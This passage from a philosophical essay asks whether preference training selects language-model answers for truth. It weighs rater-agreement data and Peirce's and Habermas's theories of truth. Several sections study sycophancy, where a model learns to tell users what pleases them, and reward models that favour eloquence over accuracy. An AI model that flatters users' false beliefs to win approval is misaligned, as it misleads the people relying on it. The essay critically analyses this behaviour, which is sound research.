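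The agreement rate does not show what the raters were agreeing about. Suppose every pair contains a better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so a rate of 72.6% gives $q \approx 0.84$, which would mean that raters usually recognize the better answer. But the rate would be about the same if raters all agreed on 45% of the pairs and had no view about the rest, choosing at random. Neither explanation tells us whether "better" meant more accurate.

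Vague instructions may add to the confusion. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this doesn't specify whether they should follow company policy, their own understanding of these words or the community's. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement in many other projects. In a 2022 project at Anthropic, the researchers deliberately let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping that their combined judgment would be wise. Coyne reads this as a case of the evidence model, though not a pure one, because the team also discussed hard cases with its raters.

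A defender would most like to know how raters work now, including whether those who rate medical answers have medical training, whether they can look things up, and how much time they have. Coyne's 2026 survey doesn't settle these questions. The company rating projects it examines most closely date from 2022 or earlier, and Coyne finds that technical reports often explain their design choices only in part or not at all. He calls for interviews with raters and for experiments on how instructions affect them. Raters in 2026 may work under much better conditions than InstructGPT's raters did, or under worse ones. But the approximation premise is a claim about actual working conditions, so a defender who can't describe those conditions hasn't yet supported it.

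### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer more recent evidence on whether raters have opinions to report. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers so unstable that they seemed to have no opinion on it. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artefacts, as when a rater misreads the task.

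Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all of these in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistencies in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored a simple greeting and the chatbot's routine reply 10, then 50, then 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different technical language.

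In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the rater had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. We can also learn little about truth from the greeting "Hi there!", because it contains no claim that could be right or wrong.

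But the errors did not simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences.

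A rater who knows that Paris is the capital of France will presumably reject "Lyon" every time. But the task also requires her to choose when she has no view about a claim, and a choice made without an opinion is no closer to the result of inquiry than a coin toss. The defender might reply that her opinion can still be idealized, because the theories concern what she would accept after inquiry or discussion, and she could inquire even if she has no opinion yet. I think this would be a good defense of the truth premise, but it doesn't support the approximation premise.

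Finding raters with stable preferences wouldn't solve the problem either. A rater who always prefers the warm answer about antibiotics, however the question is worded, passes the tests for a genuine preference but may have no belief about antibiotics. A pharmacist may be certain that antibiotics don't shorten colds but have no settled preference between two accurate ways of saying so. The tests would keep the first rater's choices and might discard the pharmacist's. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect raters who mean different things by "helpful", such as "informative" or "emotionally supportive". They also warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them.

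### Actual approval does the selecting

Suppose that raters do judge whether claims are true, and that truth is what ideal judges would endorse. It still wouldn't follow that training selected the model's states for truth, because training changes a model in response to scores derived from the choices of actual people, not ideal judges.

Suppose a kennel breeds sheepdogs from the winners of dog shows, where the judges like glossy coats. After twenty generations, its dogs have very glossy coats. Even if a good sheepdog is by definition one that an ideal shepherd would choose, that definition had no influence on which dogs the kennel bred. If the owner wants to claim that the kennel breeds for herding, he has to show that the judges gave prizes to dogs because they could herd.

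The same reasoning applies to preference training:

1. Training selects a state for whatever made the difference to the rewards that the state helped to earn.
2. Those rewards depended on the approval that raters actually gave.
3. Ideal endorsement is what people would give under conditions that did not obtain, so it rewarded nothing.
4. So training selected states for ideal endorsement only if raters gave their approval because of features that would also win ideal endorsement.

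Ideal endorsement can matter even though it never happened, just as people buy shatterproof glasses for what would happen if they dropped them. An answer can likewise have features now that would let it survive any amount of inquiry, such as agreement with the results of clinical trials. If a rater has read the trials and approves of the answer for that reason, her approval has the same cause as the ideal judges' approval would, and training does select for what ideal judges would accept. The defender can therefore meet the demand in line 4, but only with evidence about why raters approved, which the truth premise can't provide.

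The reward model adds a further gap, because training rewards the answers it predicts raters will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Two raters agree about as often, but training still sometimes rewards an answer that a rater would have rejected.

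Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined what such predictions reward. They took an open-source reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. They used a language model to label the answers for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, so the reward model favoured eloquence in itself, whatever the answer claimed. In 26% of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected. In some of these pairs the rater may have made a mistake, since the labelling model often disagreed with the rater too. The reward model was small by current standards, and the dataset was about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results are weak evidence of how today's systems treat accuracy.

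### Do raters approve of answers because they are true?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that fine-tuning does establish the connection the defender needs. Some states inside language models are arranged in ways that mirror the world, much as a map does. Williams thinks these states represent the world only if the resemblance explains the model's success at some task, because resemblance alone may be an accident or merely reflect patterns in text. What counts as success depends on which outcomes stabilized the model's behaviour during training.

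Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer succeeds if the model's task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital. Williams holds that text prediction alone gives a model the first task, whereas RLHF can give it the second, because human feedback selects against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness".

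The case is harder if the raters haven't heard either, so they approve of "Warsaw" and training reinforces it. Williams could still call the answer a failure. The model's disposition to name capitals became stable because raters had approved of correct capitals as correct, and one mistaken reward doesn't change that history. This seems right to me about capitals, which most raters know or can look up.

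But the defence depends on the history, which will differ from subject to subject. Williams relies on the fact that developers may ask raters to consider whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, but this doesn't show which of these decided the raters' choices. "Semantically appropriate" also covers more than "true", since the warm answer about antibiotics is relevant, coherent and kind. If raters mostly approved of answers about minor ailments because they were reassuring, then by Williams's own criterion the model's task there is to reassure people, and the warm answer succeeds.

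Hofweber and colleagues, who think that rewarding truthfulness can turn a model's states into beliefs, raise a similar doubt about their own view. They concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what the rater believes is true, but add that perception has the same problem, since a camera or an eye may connect us only to how things appear. Relying on appearances or beliefs does no harm as long as they vary with the facts. A working eye gives different impressions of a red apple and a green one, but a rater who knows about antibiotics only from hearsay may approve of the same answer whatever antibiotics do.

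Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, would reject this whole line of reply. He treats a language model as something people use to represent things, like a city map, and holds that norms of appropriate use determine what it represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone mistakenly uses it in Brussels. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language. Its makers define that class, first by filtering the training text and then, more specifically, by fine-tuning with human feedback. Ruyant concludes that tracking truth is not one of the model's functions and that made-up answers should not count as defects.

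That conclusion is stronger than his account supports. Ruyant counts factual constraints among those that determine which language is appropriate. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters that answers should not contain clearly false information about the world, so a false answer was a defect by OpenAI's own norms. But on this account accuracy matters only as one condition of appropriateness, and developers may rank it below others, as OpenAI did during training in 2022. The defender therefore faces a different problem, because ideal judges could agree that a text, such as a bedtime story, was appropriate without agreeing that it was true.

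As the *Machine Bullshit* result suggested, selection for approval can leave a model's information about the world intact. Williams notes that a model that only predicts text might represent the real capitals but depart from them when imitating someone bad at geography. A preference-trained model might likewise use correct information about antibiotics to work out which answer a rater will like. Williams suggests that researchers could investigate such possibilities by adjusting a model's internal states to match either the real geography or patterns in text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. For preference training, they could compare adjustments toward the facts with adjustments toward what raters believe, on questions that raters often get wrong.

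## Peirce: what inquiry would settle on in the long run

Peirce tied truth to the opinion people would reach if they kept investigating for as long as it took, so a mistake about antibiotics, whether one rater's or a whole generation's, makes no difference to what is true. This makes the truth premise easier to believe than it was on the theory of actual agreement. But a rater is paid to compare two answers once, with what she knows that day, and her verdict now has to come close to the opinion that unlimited investigation would produce.

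### From hardness to truth

Peirce came to truth through a theory of meaning. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he proposed a rule now called the pragmatic maxim. It says that we make a concept clear by working out which effects we take its object to have that might matter in practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. In *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, Legg (2014) illustrates the rule with a table. Someone may recognize that the table is hard, and may define hardness as the ability to resist pressure, but she understands hardness best when she can predict that her lunch won't fall through the table.

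Peirce then applied the rule to reality. He accepted the usual definition of the real as whatever has its characteristics regardless of what anybody thinks they are, but he found it unhelpful because we can't use it to work out what to expect. He thought the only effect of real things is to cause beliefs, so he asked how beliefs about real things differ from beliefs in fictions. His answer was that investigation brings different people to the same opinion about real things. His example was the speed of light. One astronomer measures it from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists use laboratory methods. Their results may differ at first, but they converge on a single value as each investigator improves his method. Peirce defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the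 agreement is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

Peirce saw that this seems to make reality depend on what people end up thinking. He replied that reality is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, though perhaps not of thought in general. Human perversity might even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts. The proposition would still be false, because another species able and willing to investigate would eventually reach a different opinion. On this theory, a community that had only ever read that apples are rainbow-coloured would be wrong, even if all its members agreed.

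### Inquiry without an end

Peirce later wrote less about fate and more about what *would* happen. In 1901 he defined truth as a statement's agreement with "the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1908 he denied that truth could be any actual satisfaction and identified it with the satisfaction people would find if they pursued inquiry to its ultimate conclusion.

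The word "would" creates a difficulty that Peirce had earlier dismissed. In 1878 he imagined a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and burns up before anything touches it. He answered that whether it was hard is a question about how best to arrange our language, as is any question about what would occur in circumstances that never arise. Endless investigation is one of those circumstances. If its outcome is only a matter of convenient wording, then so is the truth about every question that people never settle. The later definitions therefore require real facts about what inquiry would have shown. A defender of preference training needs them too, since nobody will ever complete the inquiry that rater approval has to approximate.

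Peirce took the idea of a limit from mathematics, and his favourite comparison was with π. One way to calculate π is to add up the series

$$\pi = 4\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{1}{9} - \cdots\right)$$

The running total is 4, then 2.67, 3.47, 2.90 and 3.34. It never equals π, but it gets as close as you like with enough terms. Legg uses the comparison with π to answer critics who took the "end of inquiry" to be a date. Bertrand Russell remarked that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wiser opinions than ours, and Rorty complained that there can no more be an ideal audience than a largest integer. Legg replies that "end" here means aim, so the theory no more requires a final audience than π requires a last decimal place. Each question could be answered at some time without there ever being a time when all of them have been answered,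 just as everyone can have a loving father without one father loving everyone.

This is a good defence of the truth premise, but the series also shows how much the approximation premise requires. After five terms we know that the total is within 0.37 of π, because in a series like this the error is never larger than the next term. We know this from the method and could not have worked it out from the totals alone. A column of 3s is much steadier than our running total and never gets any closer to π. Agreement among raters is steadiness of this kind, so it does not by itself show that their approval is close to the limit. To show that, the defender needs an equivalent of the error bound, which means both a reason to think that the procedure draws raters towards the facts and a way of telling how far it has got.

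It also isn't clear what "close" means. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected that "nearer than" makes sense for numbers but not for theories. Legg concedes that nobody can measure a theory's absolute distance from the truth, but argues that scientists compare theories all the time. If two theories are the same except that one contains an extra hypothesis, and that hypothesis successfully predicts something new, the theory containing it is nearer to the truth. A similar comparison works for colds. If antibiotics do nothing for them, treated and untreated patients should recover equally fast. Trials bear this out, which favors the correct answer over the warm one. But such a comparison could show only that one way of collecting approval gets nearer to the truth than another, not that approval is already near the truth, as the approximation premise holds.

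James and Dewey tied truth to checks people have already done. James wrote that truth "happens to an idea" when experience verifies it. Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", and held that claims are neither true nor false until someone has tested them. Peirce tied truth to what all further testing would show, which gives him a simpler account of past mistakes. When doctors first prescribed antibiotics for colds, they had no evidence that the drugs shortened colds. On Dewey's view, the claim that they did was not yet false, whereas on Peirce's it was false all along. Neither view supports the warm answer, which leads to a wasted prescription and was not based on any proper test.

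### Four ways to settle a belief

In an 1877 essay, Peirce asked how people ought to settle their beliefs. He argued that doubt is uncomfortable and inquiry is the struggle to escape it, so all we want from inquiry is a settled opinion. This raises the question of why we shouldn't settle opinion in the easiest way available, and Peirce considered four methods.

- **Tenacity.** A person clings to what he already believes and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. The method breaks down because we keep meeting people who think differently, and it occurs to us that their opinions may be as good as ours.
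- **Authority.** An institution decides what everyone should believe, teaches it to the young and punishes dissent. This can last for centuries. But no institution can regulate every opinion, and some people will notice that other countries and other ages have believed otherwise.
- **What seems agreeable to reason.** People talk freely and adopt whatever they find themselves inclined to believe. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce thought this much more respectable than authority, but complained that it turns inquiry into something like the development of taste, and taste follows fashion.
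- **Science.** People let their beliefs depend on something that their thinking cannot affect. The method assumes that there are real things which act on our senses in regular ways, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons well enough about it will reach the same conclusion.

Preference training has something of each method. A user who believes that antibiotics will help his cold shows tenacity, and a sycophantic model removes one source of disagreement that might have shaken his belief. The developers loosely resemble Peirce's authority. They write the instructions and may choose raters partly for agreeing with them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but nobody punishes a dissenting rater or tells her what to think about colds. The raters themselves come closest to following what seems agreeable to reason, since they read two answers and pick the one that strikes them as better.

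Rating becomes scientific only when something other than opinion affects the choice. Suppose a rater has taken antibiotics for every cold she has had and has always recovered within a week or so. Colds clear up by themselves, so she would have had the same experience if the drugs did nothing. Her colleague knows the trials that compared patients who took antibiotics with patients who didn't, and would have chosen differently if the results had been different. The colleague ran none of the trials, but science for Peirce is the work of a community, and she is passing on its results.

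Peirce added that science is the only method of settling opinion that can be followed rightly or wrongly. A state that settles opinion by authority can't do so wrongly by that method's own standard, because the only test is what the state thinks. Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict the choices of new raters, and this test has the same weakness. If most raters believe that antibiotics shorten colds, a reward model that reproduces their mistake will do better on the test than one that doesn't.

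*The pragmatists on truth* quotes Peirce's advice to stop saying we want "Truth" and aim instead for "a state of belief unassailable by doubt". A rater who has never thought to question antibiotics has no doubts about them, but her belief is easy to assail, since one page of trial results might be enough to make her doubt it.

### What it takes to correct an error

Peirce's distinction leaves open what a rating process would need to count as scientific. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a more exact answer without taking sides between theories of truth. Reynolds uses "arrangement" to mean a language model together with whatever records, tools, checkers and reviewers can affect a given output. An arrangement has corrective control over a subject if it can detect and repair a new error about it, which requires five features. The table applies these features to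 raters who rely on memory to judge answers about colds, and to unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs.

| Feature | What it requires | Raters judging from memory | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | Differences in the facts reach the arrangement | Only through what the raters once read or heard | The program actually runs |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a discrepancy against some standard | Only a conflict with the rater's own beliefs | The output differs from the required one |
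| Independence | The check does not simply repeat the error | Weak where raters and training text share a misconception | Good if the tests don't share the program's mistakes |
| Attribution | The signal is specific enough to guide a repair | One verdict on the whole answer | Often a particular failed input |
| Effective uptake | The arrangement can improve the output in time | Training changes the model, but towards what raters like | Training or revision can fix the program |

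The features have to work together along one path. Reynolds imagines a monitor that checks a thermometer against a separate standard and correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted. If everyone ignores the alert, the arrangement has the first four features but can't correct anything. In preference training, the raters' choices help to shape the model, so an alert is almost never ignored. For colds, the problem comes earlier on the path, in access and independence.

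A checker's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes are independent of the model's, so independence is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 medical claims wrong, and two offices of raters each misjudge 20 of the same 100. In the Lisbon office, the raters' mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, so they catch about 16 of its 20 errors. The raters in Oslo learned their medicine from the same websites as the model and catch only 2, though they are just as accurate overall. The Lisbon raters also wrongly reject about 16 correct claims, compared with 2 in Oslo, which is why Reynolds counts harmful interventions as well as repairs.

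A preference-trained model may still track something very well. How much raters like agreement or a confident tone is a fact about a group of people, and Reynolds points out that RLHF can make a model respond to that fact accurately. Sycophancy is the clearest case, since the model successfully tracks the wrong target. A Peircean can't defend this target by saying that truth is a kind of endorsement, because Peirce meant endorsement at the limit of inquiry.

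Reynolds allows that rater feedback can be directed at truth if the raters' judgments draw on something sensitive to the facts, such as records, tool results or the outcomes of actions. Accuracy should then improve mainly on subjects where raters have such evidence, though this prediction has not yet been confirmed. Reynolds proposes tests of the wider framework, including a clinical experiment in which looking up records should help mainly with questions about guidelines, and a measuring tool mainly with questions about an individual patient. If looking up records alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the framework.

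### Checks that do not depend on opinion

Some training already uses a signal of the kind Peirce wanted. A verifiable reward comes from a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Suppose a model writes a program to sort numbers in ascending order, and a unit test gives the program 3, 1, 2. If the program returns 3, 2, 1, it fails, even if a rater would find the code elegant. Training then makes the model less likely to write such programs. Reynolds says that this loop can have all five features while the check is running, if the check suits the target and is independent enough. Mathematics can work the same way, although nobody observes or measures anything, because a proof checker rejects an invalid step even if people like it.

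The benefit extends only to what the check covers. If none of the tests contains a repeated number, a program that wrongly deletes duplicates will pass them all. More tests help less than one might expect. A program that fails on 1% of inputs still has about a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. People also decide what to test, so a program can meet every requirement they wrote down and still not do what they needed.

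The benefit also depends on when the check runs. Reynolds distinguishes derivative answerability, which a model inherits from past corrections, from live answerability, which requires that a new discrepancy can affect the model's current output. Verifiable rewards strengthen derivative answerability. After training, a model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't verify a new figure. A user can correct it during a conversation, but unless the system stores the correction, it won't carry over to the next one. Peirce's inquirers, by contrast, get closer to the truth by building on one another's corrections.

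For the antibiotics question, the nearest equivalent of a unit test is a clinical trial, which nobody can run each time a model produces an answer. Developers can instead use a list of known answers, as *TruthRL* did for factual questions. A list based on trials would let the model learn from their results, but only up to the date the list was made. Many other requests, such as how to break bad news to a parent, have no obvious check.

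Training with verifiable rewards may approach Peirce's ideal, as a defender of the reply might argue, but it doesn't do so through rater approval. An answer that fails a test gets a lower reward even if every rater would have liked it, so the success of this training can't show that rater approval comes close to ideal endorsement.

### Facts that nobody can recover

The main difficulty for Peirce's version of the truth premise concerns facts that have left no trace. Legg collects examples from several critics. J. J. C. Smart suggested the claim that on a certain date in 1941 Winston Churchill sneezed twice more than Franklin Roosevelt. Mark Johnston offered the number of cakes on a particular tray at a party years ago, and Hartry Field the number of dinosaurs that ever lived.

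Churchill's case alone raises a problem if we suppose that no inquiry, however long, could now establish whether he sneezed an even or an odd number of times that day. By the truth premise, each answer is true only if inquiry would settle on it, so neither is true. But he sneezed some whole number of times, possibly zero, and every whole number is even or odd. We must therefore give up the truth premise, the supposition that inquiry would fail, or the conviction that there is a fact about his sneezes at all.

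Peirce raised the problem himself, with a verse about gems in the dark caves of the ocean, and replied that it is "unphilosophical" to assume that investigation would not answer a clear question if people carried it far enough. He asked who would have thought, a few years earlier, that we could know what the stars are made of. Legg adds a story that Peirce told about the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could never discover. According to Peirce, the spectroscope was invented almost immediately after Comte wrote this.

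The story is a good reason not to declare any particular question hopeless. Smart may have been too confident when he insisted that we already know enough science to rule out an answer about the sneezes. But the truth premise requires inquiry to reach *every* truth, and our uncertainty about which facts are lost doesn't show that none are. In the same way, we can't be certain before a lottery draw that any particular ticket will lose, even though nearly all of them will.

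Another reply is to deny that claims beyond all inquiry mean anything. Legg argues this about Johnston's "Enigmas", entities that we could not detect even in principle. By the pragmatic maxim, talk of such entities is meaningless because it gives us nothing to expect. Even if this argument works for Enigmas, it doesn't work for the sneezes, because anyone in the room could have counted them.

People ask chatbots about lost facts too. A user may want to know why his great-grandfather left his village, when the family kept no letters and everyone who knew him is dead. A rater may well prefer a moving and specific story to an admission that nobody knows. Further inquiry would neither support nor contradict the story, so the rater would be approving one particular answer to a question on which inquiry would never settle, however long it continued.

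### A hope in place of a definition

Many of Peirce's recent readers avoid the problem by claiming less for his theory. The philosopher Cheryl Misak thinks looking for a definition of truth is pointless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she offers a "pragmatic elucidation", an account of what we do with the concept. On this account, someone who calls a belief true is committed to its standing up to doubt, however far people could fruitfully inquire. (Wright's superassertible claims are similar.) Convergence on an answer then becomes what philosophers, following Kant, call a regulative hope, something inquirers have to hope for if inquiry is to make sense.

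A detective, for example, treats a case as solvable because otherwise there would be no point in interviewing anyone. It doesn't follow that she could solve every murder, and certainly not that what makes someone the murderer is that detectives would eventually name them.

There is good evidence that Peirce moved in this direction. Legg cites Christopher Hookway's view that Peirce came to think of convergence as a hope rather than as fate. In a 1908 letter to Victoria Welby, Peirce said he did not claim it was infallibly true that there is any belief a person would reach by inquiring far enough. He claimed only "that that alone is what I call Truth". Even the 1878 essay, *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, exists in two wordings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's quotation, the followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation will answer every question to which they can apply it, while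 another text has them "animated by a cheerful hope".

The evidence is mixed. The letter still reserves the word "Truth" for what inquiry would reach. Legg also speaks of a regulative hope, but writes that agreement among inquirers constitutes truth, although no number of inquirers can guarantee it. Robert Lane's reading goes further in the opposite direction. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book on Peirce, Lane finds an account of truth as representation behind the convergence theory. The introduction calls this interpretation controversial.

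If convergence is only a hope, lost facts are no longer a problem. We can hope to answer each question we take up while accepting that we may fail, and there can still be a truth about Churchill's sneezes. But this reading no longer supplies the truth premise, on which a claim is true *if and only if* it would receive ideal endorsement, because hoping for convergence doesn't guarantee that every truth would be endorsed. Misak's elucidation describes what speakers commit themselves to when they call a claim true, not what makes it true, and they can make that commitment whether truth consists in endorsement or in fitting the facts. Legg says explicitly that Peirce's account does not contradict the correspondence theory, and *The pragmatists on truth* quotes Peirce describing truth as the conformity of a representation to its object, the kind of definition he thought uninformative but not false.

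The defender could give up the lost facts and limit the truth premise to questions that inquiry can settle. Whether antibiotics shorten colds is one of them, so perhaps the critic should care only about the restricted version. On such questions, truth and the eventual opinion of inquirers do coincide. But the reply also needs endorsement to be what makes the claim true, as the election case showed. Peirce's account of science suggests the opposite order of explanation. Inquirers converge because real things act on them in regular ways, whatever they would prefer to believe. Patients who take antibiotics recover from colds no faster than those who don't, and that is why inquirers would settle on the view that antibiotics don't shorten colds.

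## Habermas: agreement reached without pressure or manipulation

Peirce's theory of truth depends on how far people have carried their investigation. Peirce paid less attention to how they treat one another along the way, although a charming or powerful speaker can bring people to agree on something that no evidence supports. Habermas made this treatment central. In the theory he published in 1973, a claim is true if everyone would agree to it in a discussion that only good reasons could decide. This version of the truth premise is attractive here because it gives no weight to a rater who picks an answer for its warmth. But preference training selects a model's answers because they win approval, whether through good reasons or something else.

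### The ideal speech situation

Habermas set out the theory in his essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). He objected to the correspondence theory on the grounds that we can't compare a statement directly with reality. When somebody doubts a claim, we can only give reasons for it, and the reasons are further statements. So he held that a statement is true if everyone who could ever join the argument about it, including people not yet born, would agree to it.

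Actual agreement can't be enough, because people can agree out of fear or because somebody has deceived them. Nor can we check one agreement by seeking a second, which might have the same fault. Habermas therefore looked at the form of the discussion. He described an "ideal speech situation" that meets four conditions:

- Everyone has an equal chance to start a discussion and keep it going with questions, answers and objections.
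- Everyone has an equal chance to offer claims, explanations and justifications and to challenge other people's, so that no assumption escapes criticism.
- Everyone has an equal chance to express feelings, wishes and intentions, so that the participants don't deceive one another or themselves about what they are after.
- Everyone has an equal chance to give orders and refuse them, and to call others to account, so that nobody can settle the question by rank.

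A teaching summary, *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, mentions only equal chances to take part and to offer justifications. The other two conditions matter because people's relationships outside a discussion affect what they can say in it. A junior nurse may be allowed to speak at a meeting about prescriptions, but if the consultant she disagrees with decides on her next contract, she doesn't have an equal chance to contradict him. Habermas thought that when all four conditions hold, only "the unforced force of the better argument" can change anyone's mind.

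No real discussion is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* identifies a forerunner of the ideal in Habermas's early work on salons, where people were supposed to discuss common concerns as equals, free of social and economic pressure, though it adds that this was probably never fully achieved. Habermas nevertheless thought that people rely on the ideal whenever they argue seriously. If a friend agrees with you that a river is safe, and you then learn that she agreed only because she was afraid of you, you can't still treat her agreement as support for your view. *Kantian Pragmatism and Truth* (2020) describes his wider project as a search for the universal and unavoidable conditions of communicative rationality.

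### Seeking understanding and seeking an effect

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Antibiotics won't help your cold, so I'm not prescribing any." On Habermas's account, she is making three claims at once: that what she says about antibiotics is true, that it is right for her to refuse, and that she is sincere. (The 1973 essay also listed a claim to be intelligible.) The patient can challenge the first by asking about the trials, the second by asking whether the clinic's rules allow her to refuse, and the third by asking whether she just wants to end the appointment. Argument can settle whether the first two claims hold, but sincerity shows mainly in conduct, such as whether she takes antibiotics for her own colds.

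Habermas later built a theory of society around the difference between two ways of using language. A speaker who seeks understanding wants the hearer to accept her claim for reasons he is free to examine, and she owes him an answer if he refuses. A speaker who acts strategically uses words to bring about an effect. Strategic speech can be open, as in a threat, but manipulation works only while the hearer doesn't recognize it. The doctor could tell her patient exactly what she is trying to do without making it less likely to work, but a salesman who praises a customer's taste so that she won't ask about the battery can't tell her that and expect the praise to work.

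### Why Habermas gave up the definition

In *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, Habermas stopped defining truth as ideal agreement. Critics, including the philosophers Albrecht Wellmer and Cristina Lafont, had argued that the definition confused truth with very good justification. New evidence can leave a true claim unjustified without making it false.

A fair discussion protects people from bullying and deceit but not from ignorance. If the doctors who bled their patients had discussed the practice in 1700 with no rank, fees or vanity to distort the argument, they would still have had no controlled trials, and they might well have agreed that bleeding cures fevers. Habermas could have required participants to have all the relevant evidence, but then the theory would need something like Peirce's endless inquiry. Brandom's complaint that such conditions tacitly assume the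 notion of truth would also apply, since "all the relevant evidence" may just mean whatever evidence it takes to get the answer right.

Wellmer also argued that people in a free discussion agree because the reasons convince them. Their agreement adds nothing to those reasons, so it is hard to see how it could be what makes the claim true.

Habermas's later account starts from action. People who walk onto a bridge take its soundness for granted. If a crack appears, they stop and argue about whether the bridge is safe, and they cross again once engineers have removed the doubt. When they act, they rely on a world that is the same for everyone and independent of their descriptions of it. The bridge's soundness doesn't depend on the argument that justifies their trust in it.

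Habermas kept much of the old theory. He still held that argument is the only way to settle a disputed claim, and that people who argue have to assume nobody is shutting them out, deceiving them or forcing them. He also kept the original definition for moral rightness. In his view, there is no independent world of moral facts, so a norm is right if everyone it affects could agree to it under ideal conditions.

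A defender of preference training therefore can't cite the later Habermas in support of the truth premise, except perhaps on moral questions. Even there, agreement has to come from the people the norm affects, after they have argued about it, not from 40 contractors who compare answers separately. The defender can still hold the 1973 theory, since Habermas's change of mind doesn't refute it, or make the weaker claim that free agreement is our best evidence of truth. Either way, the argument requires that raters' approval result from reasons.

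### A speaker selected for winning approval

Rating work falls short of the ideal speech situation partly because of working conditions. A rater usually can't question the instructions, argue with other raters, or raise an objection with the model and get a reply. Developers could change much of this, and an AI mediator named after Habermas and debate between models are both attempts to do so.

The speaker's role is harder to change, because preference training defines it. If one answer scores well because it cites a clinical trial and another scores equally well because it flatters the user, the training objective gives both the same credit. Habermas's conditions are meant to distinguish agreement based on reasons from agreement reached in any other way, and the training objective has no term for that distinction.

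The argument that a language model's speech is strategic does not depend on the model having intentions, which it may not have. Imagine a strawberry seller who tries a dozen signs and each week keeps the ones that sold the most fruit. After a year, the sign reads "Picked this morning," which is false on most days. The seller never set out to deceive anyone and may not have read the sign for months. The customers' belief that the fruit is fresh is still no evidence that it is, because the sign would be there whether or not it was true.

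The breach of Habermas's condition doesn't make a model's answers false, because a speaker who wants to win can also have the better case, as lawyers sometimes do. But it means we can't infer from the raters' agreement that reasons produced it. We need to know what else influences the raters and how optimization uses those influences.

### When optimization favours agreement

The best-studied case is sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which preference training increases it. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief ($A = 1$) and those that correct it ($A = 0$).

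Let $k$ be the strength of optimization, meaning 1 divided by the penalty weight $\beta$ in the training objective. If training reaches the exact optimum, it turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{k r(y)}}{Z_k}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, and $Z_k$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. From this, Shapira and colleagues obtain the change in the share of agreeing answers:

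$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, e^{k r}\big)}{Z_k}$$

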